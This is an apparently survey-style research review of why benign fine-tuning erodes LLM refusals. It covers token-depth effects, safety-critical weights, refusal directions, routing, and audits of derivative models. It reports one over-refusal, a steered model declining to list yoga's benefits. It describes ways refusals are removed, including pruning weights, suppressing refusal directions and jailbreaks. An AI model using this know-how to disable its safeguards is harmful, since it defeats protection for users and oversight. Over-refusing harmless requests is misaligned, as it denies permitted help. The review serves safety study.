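The difference between the chat and base models at position k is KL(π_chat(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎)), where x is the request and y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before position k. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterward, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

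The opening of a reply has a large effect on the rest of it. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 42.1% of harmful requests. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start them with harmful text. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to learn from.

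Much can depend on the first token of a reply. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with either "I" (a refusal) or "Sure", and starts with "Sure" 2% of the time. Fine-tuning then raises only the score for "Sure" (the number that the model converts into a probability). After "Sure", a shallow model finishes a harmful answer 95% of the time, compared with 10% for a deeper one.

| Increase in the score for "Sure" | Replies starting with "Sure" | Harmful replies, shallow model | Harmful replies, deeper model |
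|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 13% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 53% | 50% | 5.3% |

The change is even more abrupt if the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the probability of "Sure" from 49% to 51% then turns every refusal of this request into an attempt to answer it.

Harmless training data can cause such a shift because chat models also open their helpful replies with stock phrases, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many task datasets go straight to the answer. The model assigns very low probability to the first tokens of these answers, so they produce much larger gradients than later tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates also disturb the openings of refusals. In their full training of Llama-2-7B-Chat on chat summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 updates, but had reached only 25.5%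 after more than 600.

To test this explanation, they limited how far training could change the first five tokens. Their method multiplies each token's gradient by a weight:

w = 2σ(βΔ), where Δ = log π₀(token) − log πθ(token)

Here π₀ is the safety-trained model, πθ is the model in training, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the training token more probable than it was under π₀. A larger β makes it shrink sooner. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest.

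They also used warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training with and without each measure.

| Training data | Ordinary SFT | Warm-up only | Token limits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
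| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Limiting how much training changes the first tokens of a response clearly protects refusals when the data is harmful. When the data is harmless, learning-rate warm-up alone works almost as well, and on chat summaries the token limits had no effect without warm-up. Warm-up shrinks the early updates for every token, so these results show that oversized early updates cause much of the damage, but not that the first tokens are responsible.

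A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. The team gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on refusing 256 harmful requests, and half the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Ordinary SFT on chat summaries then raised the ASR to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without the extra training. Ordinary extra refusals might have helped too, but they did not in Guo and colleagues' harsher runs, where Llama 3.1's ASR reached 85.7% after training on 256 extra refusals and 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 75.4% without the refusals.

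Changing the training method can also make safety alignment less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100.

The explanation fits reasoning models less well. The tests of DeepSeek's distilled models showed that a model can begin its trace with "Okay" and still refuse, so its decision doesn't depend on a fixed opening.

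### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for weights in Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusing but not for much else. They gave each weight w this score:

Importance = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

L is the model's loss on one example, so the score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight w became zero. The team scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary Alpaca examples. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

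Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in this way raised the ASR from 0% to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. When weights important for ordinary answers were not spared, accuracy fell to about 35%. A related method, which removed a few directions from each weight matrix, raised the ASR to 71% with no loss of accuracy.

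If fine-tuning weakened refusals by changing these weights, freezing them should prevent that. Wei and colleagues froze different shares of the weights, starting with those most important for safety, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca. The table shows the resulting ASR.

| Share frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
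| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only in the shortest run. The training was probably harsh, since 100 random Alpaca examples raised the same model's attack success rate to only 13% in an experiment described earlier. Freezing might help more when the training is milder.

The two results are compatible. A model may need a weight in order to refuse, yet stop refusing even if that weight doesn't change, because the weight's effect depends on the signals it receives from other weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

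*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why fixed protections might fail. Moving a model's weights even slightly in a few particular directions sharply changes its safe behavior. Training may start out at right angles to all of these directions, but the curvature of the training loss can bend its path toward them.

Under these conditions, the distance the weights move in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. The loss of safe behavior grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, so safe behavior could appear to collapse suddenly even though the underlying process is steady.

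The proof covers only early training, and it is about the fall in the log probability of safe answers, not the attack success rate. The main experiments tested a simpler prediction, that damaging datasets move the weights more in the sensitive directions. This held for most datasets when the team trained all the weights of two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but they found no clear relationship when they trained with LoRA.

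Guo and colleagues also found that refusals depend on few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues propose that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If the model gives a text probability p, the text can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter file. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space overall by favoring the largest dataset.

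From this they derive a rule for what happens when a small amount of new data disturbs the model:

|D_pre| × ΔKL_pre ≈ |D_safe| × ΔKL_safe

|D| is the size of a dataset, and ΔKL is how much worse the model's predictions fit that dataset after the disturbance. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

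The derivation assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, each weighted by its size. Real training happens in stages, and the latest stage can have a large effect even if it is small. For example, safety training is also tiny compared with pretraining, yet it noticeably changes the model.

In one of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training on an earlier checkpoint's answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 against 0.1721). This suggests that moving back toward the base model is easier, but the earlier checkpoints' answers may just be easier to predict.

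In the other, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. Safety also dropped faster at first in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But unsafe examples teach unsafe answers directly, so these results don't show that harmless training would cause the same return.

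### Are refusals simply forgotten?

The SFT loss includes only the examples in the current dataset. If none of those examples call for a refusal, the loss doesn't penalize the model for ceasing to refuse, and updates made for other reasons can overwrite that behavior. Ordinary forgetting should also affect every other skill missing from the new data.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models usually forget. It compared nearly 30 pairs of models, one from before a training stage and one from after, and counted the individual questions whose answers changed from right to wrong. Average accuracy can hide such losses. If 15 of 100 answers become wrong and 5 become right, accuracy falls by only 10 points.

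Some of these changes are lucky guesses that later fail. For questions with k options, the team subtracts the share expected by chance:

Chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, this is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, so the corrected figure in the example is 13%.

Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually caused low (under 10%) to moderate (10% to 20%) forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training chat models on small sets of reasoning traces caused very little forgetting. Forgetting was much higher in some models trained heavily on code, partly because they stopped following the required answer format.

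Refusals can disappear much faster than factual knowledge. The s1.1 models, which were trained on 1,000 reasoning traces, were among those that forgot little. Yet in the earlier comparison with RLVR, the 32-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers more than four times as often as the model it was trained from. Knowing a fact is different from tending to refuse, so the two measures are not equivalent, but the contrast is large.

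Guo and colleagues compared refusals with other skills more directly. They trained models on science questions or news facts, then on 100 Alpaca examples. After the Alpaca training, Llama's science score fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%, while most refusals disappeared in similar runs. But Llama had scored 92.6% before the science training, so the science test mainly measured knowledge from pretraining. Qwen's news score is the fairest comparison, because the news training had raised it from 32.1 to 39.4. It then fell only to 37.9, so this recently learned skill mostly survived.

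Training may also hide a skill rather than erase it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a small model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they began training it on new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. After they retrained it on half of the old questions, it answered the other half almost perfectly, so it still had the facts but had stopped using them to answer.

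Refusals return just as easily. After Guo and colleagues weakened refusals with 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after 5,000 Alpaca examples. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that hidden forgetting and shallow safety training are the same phenomenon, since a change to the first few tokens could explain both why refusals are lost and why they are easily recovered.

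However, easy recovery is limited evidence that the earlier safety training survived. Guo and colleagues also made the damaged models begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 extra refusals. Base models with no safety training also become much safer after such an opening, so this drop doesn't show that the earlier training survived. The ASR fell further, from 59.6% to 2.1%, for the version with about 10,000 extra refusals, which suggests that the larger amount of safety training had some lasting effect. A better test would compare how many examples a damaged model and a base model need to learn to refuse.

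### Where the explanations disagree

Elasticity and ordinary forgetting imply different effects of extra safety training. If elasticity causes the loss, models with more safety training should lose refusals faster. After Guo and colleagues' full training on 100 harmless examples, the versions with 10,000 extra refusals had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than those with 256 in all four comparisons across two models and two datasets, by about 5 to 26 points. Elasticity may describe what happens with harmful data, but these results are the opposite of what it would lead us to expect.

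Elasticity should also be stronger in larger models, but Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forget less. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested risky harmless examples, the ASR was also lower for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the 14-billion-parameter one. They had chosen those examples using an 8-billion-parameter model, so the examples may just have suited the largest model less well.

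The timing of the safety loss is harder to interpret. In the run on chat summaries, most of the rise in Llama 2's attack success rate came in the first 10 updates, as expected if safety depended mainly on a few opening tokens. Qwen3-8B became much less safe only after its weights had drifted for some time, which better fits a gradual movement into sensitive directions. The Llama run updated all the weights and the Qwen run used LoRA, so the training method may explain the difference. Warm-up also prevented most of Llama's safety loss over the whole run, so the early damage probably came from a few oversized updates rather than the total amount of training.

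## What happens to the internal signal that triggers a refusal?

After benign fine-tuning, a model usually still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones, but that difference leads to a refusal less often. The evidence that models still recognize harm is fairly good, but it is less clear where the link between recognizing harm and refusing breaks.

### The refusal direction

A language model processes a prompt in successive steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that separate one kind of prompt from another.

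Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average of a(x) over harmful prompts − average of a(x) over harmless prompts

Here a(x) is the list of activations for prompt x at one layer and one token position after the user's instruction. They calculated r for every layer and several positions, then chose the version with the most effect on refusals as the refusal direction.

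The projection a(x) · r / |r| measures how strongly a new prompt x activates the refusal direction r. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is the difference, (2, 0), and a prompt at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, which is closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1.

The direction also has a causal effect on refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing it made the models answer many harmful requests they normally refused, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

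However, the formula doesn't establish whether r represents harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of both, because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the internal signals for harmfulness and refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markup, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

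The team then tested the two directions on harmless instructions, adding a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

The second result is less convincing, because the refusal direction might simply make negative words such as "No" more likely. A commenter on the team's LessWrong post argued that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question. The researchers replied that the direction may trigger the wording of a refusal rather than a deeper decision to decline. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment than that the refusal direction leaves it unchanged.

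The separation seems to be common. *HARC* (2026) reports distinct harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. It also finds that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction and others the harmfulness direction, so a model that answers a disguised request may or may not have represented it as harmful.

### How harmfulness directions develop during training

Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished Instruct model. They calculated one direction for harm in general and one for each of seven categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They used the same subtraction as Arditi and colleagues, with Alpaca prompts as the harmless set, so their directions may partly reflect refusal.

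The directions fell into three groups, with high similarity within each group and less between them. The first group came from early and middle pretraining, the second from late pretraining and the finished base model, and the third from the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The largest single shift came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Maruyama and Pace don't know how many training steps separate those two, so the size of the shift may partly reflect the amount of training.

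The general harmfulness direction changed little after SFT, yet the same model's score on the Do Anything Now jailbreaks fell at both later stages, as described earlier. Refusals of jailbreaks can apparently weaken while this direction stays nearly the same. But similarity between directions doesn't measure how strongly a disguised request activates them, so the jailbreaks may still have kept the model from detecting the harm.

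The directions for violence, drugs and most kinds of crime stayed close to the general direction. The direction for privacy moved somewhat closer during SFT but stayed much farther away than the others, and the categories never merged into one direction.

Maruyama and Pace also used directions from different checkpoints to steer the finished model. Directions from late pretraining changed its refusal rate modestly, while directions from any checkpoint after SFT had a much larger effect. Strengthening harmfulness could make the model refuse nearly everything, but weakening it only slightly lowered the refusal rate, which was about 31% without steering on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Harmfulness therefore seems to be one of several inputs to a refusal.

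*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change between base models and their SFT and Instruct versions. The refusal direction differed considerably, while the direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed much the same. Refusal directions from the post-trained models also worked in the base models, but those from the base models had little effect in the post-trained ones. This suggests that much of the mechanism for refusing develops during post-training, while the internal representation of truth comes mostly from pretraining.

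### Do fine-tuned models still recognize harm?

*DataShield* tested this by comparing Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after benign fine-tuning. Activations on harmful prompts moved only slightly toward the harmless side of the harmfulness direction, but much farther along a direction associated with complying. Activations on harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separate. The study concludes that the model could still detect harm but had become more likely to comply.

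The clear separation is weaker evidence than it looks. Maruyama and Pace measured how well their directions distinguished harmful test prompts from harmless Alpaca prompts, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an earlier draft, they report a score of about 0.9 even near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing. Individual words were enough to tell the two sets apart. When they used harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones, the score started near chance and rose during training. *DataShield* also took its harmless prompts from Alpaca, so some of the separation it found may reflect wording rather than an understanding of harm.

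Asking the model whether a request is unsafe avoids this problem. The reasoning models tested by Yong and Bach labeled nearly all harmful requests unsafe, but every prompt in that test was harmful, so a model that labeled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The models' reasoning traces are better evidence, because they often described a specific request as harmful or illegal before the model answered it.

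Models also seem to keep recognizing harmful requests after harsher training. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. They propose using this signal as a safety filter. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, a filter based on Qwen2's activations was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the separate classifier Llama Guard 3.

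### The routing account

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo and colleagues propose an explanation for how a model can recognize harm and still comply. They argue that pretraining gives a model its representations of harmful content, and safety training teaches it to route them to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning then disrupts this route in the layers closest to the output, while leaving much of the earlier processing intact.

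The main example is the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on about 10,000 extra refusals, which lost most of its refusals after full training on 100 Alpaca examples. A version trained for safety with DPO instead of SFT also weakened. Its attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and reached 67.9% after 5,000.

Guo and colleagues examined the route in three ways. They began with its sensitivity to small changes in the weights, which they call sharpness:

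Sharpness = largest value, over all directions v of length 1, of the average of (g · v)²

Here g is the gradient of the log probability of a refusal to a harmful prompt. A high value means a small change to the weights in the most sensitive direction could greatly change how likely the model is to refuse.

The extra safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, it kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices. In a similar experiment with science questions, where g came from correct answers, sharpness in the last layer rose only about 1.2-fold.

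The loss of refusals may partly cause the rise, rather than result from it. If a refusal depended on one token with probability p, the gradient for that token's score would be 1 − p. If p fell from 99% to 90%, the squared gradient would grow 100-fold, even if the model's structure were no more fragile. This doesn't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change may still be informative.

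For the next measurement, they decoded the activations after every layer as if that layer were the last. This gives a score for each possible first token of the reply, from which they calculated a margin:

Margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

Before the Alpaca training, the margin of refusal-token scores over compliance-token scores became positive near the output, so the model refused. Afterwards, the scores for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliance tokens rose earlier and higher. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

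That measurement only observes the model, so Guo and colleagues also intervened. They ran both versions on the same harmful prompt, copied one layer's activations from the safe version into the damaged one, and measured how much of the margin returned:

Effect = (margin after copying − damaged margin) / (safe margin − damaged margin)

If the damaged margin were −6 and the safe margin 4, a margin of 3.7 after copying would give an effect of 0.97. The effect grew with layer depth, and copying the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe margin. Copying from the damaged version into the safe one made the safe version's margin negative.

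The 96.9% figure shows little, because almost nothing happens between the last layer and the choice of the next token, so copying that layer nearly copies the safe model's first word. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative. If the damage were mostly in the early layers, restoring activations in the middle should have brought back most of the margin.

To test whether sharpness matters, the team also repeated the fine-tuning with ASAM, a method that steers training away from weights where small changes have large effects. The table shows the ASR with ordinary full training and with ASAM.

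| Model | Before | 100 examples, ordinary | 100 examples, ASAM | 5,000 examples, ordinary | 5,000 examples, ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 63.3% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 42.1% | 67.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 24.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% |

ASAM helped in every case except Qwen2.5 with 5,000 examples, but it never came close to preserving all the refusals. The ASAM runs also used smaller batches and usually preserved more general knowledge, so ASAM may have helped partly by changing the models less overall.

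Training on just 10 to 50 examples was enough to restore refusals. This also fits the routing account, because if the harm signal survives, a few examples should be enough to reconnect it to refusing. But as the previous section explained, quick relearning doesn't prove that the original safety training survived. Recovery had little effect on general knowledge, although scores on a test of yes-or-no reading questions fell by 10.6 points for the fully trained Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals and by 13.0 points for the matching Qwen version.

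### Does the refusal direction itself move?

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated the refusal direction during benign fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B chat models with LoRA for 10 passes over 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca examples. In all three models, the direction turned steadily away from where it began, changing fastest in the first pass. The change was strong in the layers near the output, which fits the late disruption that Guo and colleagues describe.

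This drift could also be a side effect of the model refusing less. The direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and part of that difference comes from the model refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. If the model starts answering both, that part shrinks and the direction turns, regardless of why the model started to comply.

Du, Fan and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the drift by adding a penalty to the training loss:

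Loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of |r · a − r · a₀|

Here r is the original refusal direction, a is the activation for a token in a training answer, and a₀ is the activation for the same token before training. The sum covers every layer and token. The penalty discourages these activations from shifting along r but doesn't restrict shifts in other directions.

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on six tests, four of which use jailbreaks. The constant penalty had an α of 0.1 or 0.2. The early penalty had an α of 1 or 2 and was followed by ordinary training.

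| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Constant penalty | Early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

Both penalties reduced the drift and the attack success rate, and accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within a point of ordinary training. This is some of the best evidence that changes along the refusal direction help cause the loss of refusals, because the researchers intervened in training and the models still learned the task. But refusals still weakened substantially, especially in Llama 3, so these changes are probably only part of the cause.

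The original model's refusal direction can still help a fine-tuned model resist jailbreaks, even after fine-tuning has shifted that direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) studied Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on medical data. Fine-tuning can change the layer where researchers find the refusal direction, so the study added the original model's direction at the fine-tuned model's new layer. The attack score for a jailbreak that adds an optimized string fell from 31 to 4. The fine-tuned model already refused plain harmful requests, with an attack success rate of 0% before and after the direction was added.

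Fine-tuning can weaken a refusal signal as well as change its direction. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that harmful prompts activated the original refusal directions less strongly after they fine-tuned a model on ten harmful examples. Their measurement doesn't show that harmless data has the same effect.

### A late drop in reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the signal can weaken just before the answer begins. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied it to each token of the reasoning trace. In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted chance of refusing rose and stayed high through most of the trace, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the trace. Safer models, such as Qwen3's thinking version, showed little or no drop.

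The researchers attributed the drop in the refusal signal to a small number of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off about 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% in the less safe models. Ending the reasoning trace early also reduced the drop and led to more refusals, which matches the *SafeChain* results with empty traces.

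The high scores during the trace may partly reflect the topic. The classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it could have learned to detect harmful topics as well as a coming refusal. But the topic stays the same until the end, so this doesn't fully explain the drop. It also doesn't fully explain why switching off the heads restored refusals.

These results are better evidence of how finished reasoning models work than of what later training removed. Two of the main examples, DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, started from base models, so the drop in those models can't be damage to a chat model's earlier safety training.

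### How far these findings reach

Refusal may involve more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which could control refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, lack of ability, and missing information. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, probably because they share a common core. A single direction can therefore be useful for controlling refusals without capturing everything that fine-tuning changes.

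Strengthening a direction, copying activations or switching off attention heads shows what controls a finished model's replies, but doesn't establish why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. Of the interventions described here, only ASAM and the refusal-direction penalty changed the fine-tuning itself to test a possible cause. The movements that *DataShield* measured, and the drift without a penalty, are only correlated with higher compliance.

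Another limit is that the before-and-after measurements of routing and drift come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion. Larger models can also become more harmful after benign fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on Dolly raised harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.20 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.22 for a 32-billion-parameter one. But the learning rate was high, at 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the scores don't measure whether the models still recognized the harm.

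## How do derivatives of open-weight models compare with their parents?

Derivatives of open-weight models often refuse less than their parents. In the broadest audit of public models, the typical loss was about two points, but a few models lost far more and some became safer. Several of the largest published gaps are doubtful because the derivative may never have started with its supposed parent's refusal behavior.

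People make derivatives by continuing to train released weights with SFT, preference optimization or reinforcement learning, or by merging the weights of several models without further training. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved 834,963 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Of these, 49,982 had a valid adapter file, which holds the small matrices that methods such as LoRA train.

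Anyone can download a parent model and its derivative and give both the same tests, so each pair is a natural experiment. It shows what happens when developers, rather than safety researchers, choose the training data and settings for their own purposes. But developers change many things at once and may not document them all.

Some developers deliberately remove refusals from derivatives of open-weight models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safety guardrails, including 3,471 original models. Accidental losses of refusals are harder to find because developers don't advertise them.

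### A helpfulness derivative of Llama 3.1 70B

NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B is one of the clearest cases. According to its model card, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct*, NVIDIA started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and aimed to make its answers more helpful. The table gives Lambert and colleagues' scores for both models and for Hermes 3, a derivative from the company Nous Research. Higher scores mean safer behavior, but XSTest and WildJailbreak also reward answering harmless prompts.

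| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Nemotron 70B | Hermes 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.6 | 84.4 | 54.7 |
| XSTest | 87.1 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 81.3 | 84.9 | 66.6 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 71.0 | 60.5 | 56.3 |
| Do Anything Now | 80.0 | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 59.2 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| Average | 76.5 | 69.0 | 57.9 |

The Do Anything Now test accounts for nearly all of Nemotron's 7.5-point drop. Without it, the two models' averages are almost identical (75.8 and 75.6). Llama refused 240 of the test's 300 jailbreaks and Nemotron refused 109, a difference far too large to be chance. The gain on HarmBench is only about 12 replies and may be chance. Nemotron therefore kept refusing plain requests but stopped refusing many role-play jailbreaks, much as the Tülu 3 models did during DPO.

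*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the training. The team first built a reward model from human ratings and comparisons of answers. They then used REINFORCE, sampling four answers to each prompt and rewarding those the reward model scored highly. Refusals still weakened, even though the objective included a KL penalty, the learning rate was low (5 × 10⁻⁷), and the best checkpoint came after only 95 steps.

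The reward model chose correctly 95.1% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers refusing an unsafe request to complying with it. But the training prompts contained no unsafe content, so this preference could do little to preserve Nemotron's refusals. Training may have made Nemotron more willing to follow elaborate instructions in general, including instructions to play an unrestricted character, though nobody has tested that explanation.

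The model's other test scores showed no sign of a problem. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, while its scores in general knowledge and grade-school mathematics stayed within a point of the parent's. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues concluded that the training had not caused catastrophic forgetting, but they did not report a refusal test for the finished model.

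### Why Hermes 3 is a different case

Hermes 3 70B has a safety average 18.6 points below that of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but this gap does not measure lost refusals, because Hermes 3 70B started from the pretrained model, according to the metadata for Nous Research's *Hermes 3*. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) is ambiguous on this point, because its phrase "base models" could simply mean the Llama 3.1 models that training started from. The largest versions show a similar gap, with safety averages of 65.8 for Hermes 3 405B and 86.8 for Llama 3.1 405B Instruct.

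Nous Research also chose not to teach refusals and removed them from its training data, arguing that guardrails belong in the systems built around a model. Tülu 3 70B started from the same pretrained model as Nous's model and reached a safety average of 88.3, so the choice of training data matters a great deal.

Hermes 3 still refuses many harmful requests. Its XSTest score of 89.3% means it refused at least three quarters of the unsafe prompts. The filter may have missed some refusals, or the model may have learned to refuse from assistant conversations in its pretraining data.

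### An audit of community models

To compare more derivatives, Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) searched Hugging Face for small models released since September 2024. They found about 2,700 derivatives of four popular models and used a keyword filter to narrow these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each derivative's documentation described its task, training method, data and safety. The researchers picked a varied set by hand from the best-documented models and tested derivatives of two parents, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B.

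This procedure favors well-documented models, so the results can't show what share of all Hugging Face derivatives became less safe. The table leaves out Llama's pretrained version and two models made unsafe on purpose, which were also tested, and shows how many points each remaining model gained or lost relative to its parent. The safety score averages results on five test sets, including jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model processes). The last column covers harmless prompts that models may wrongly refuse.

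| Derivative | Parent | Safety | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Llama | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | +0.5 | −23.0 |
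| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 | −29.7 |

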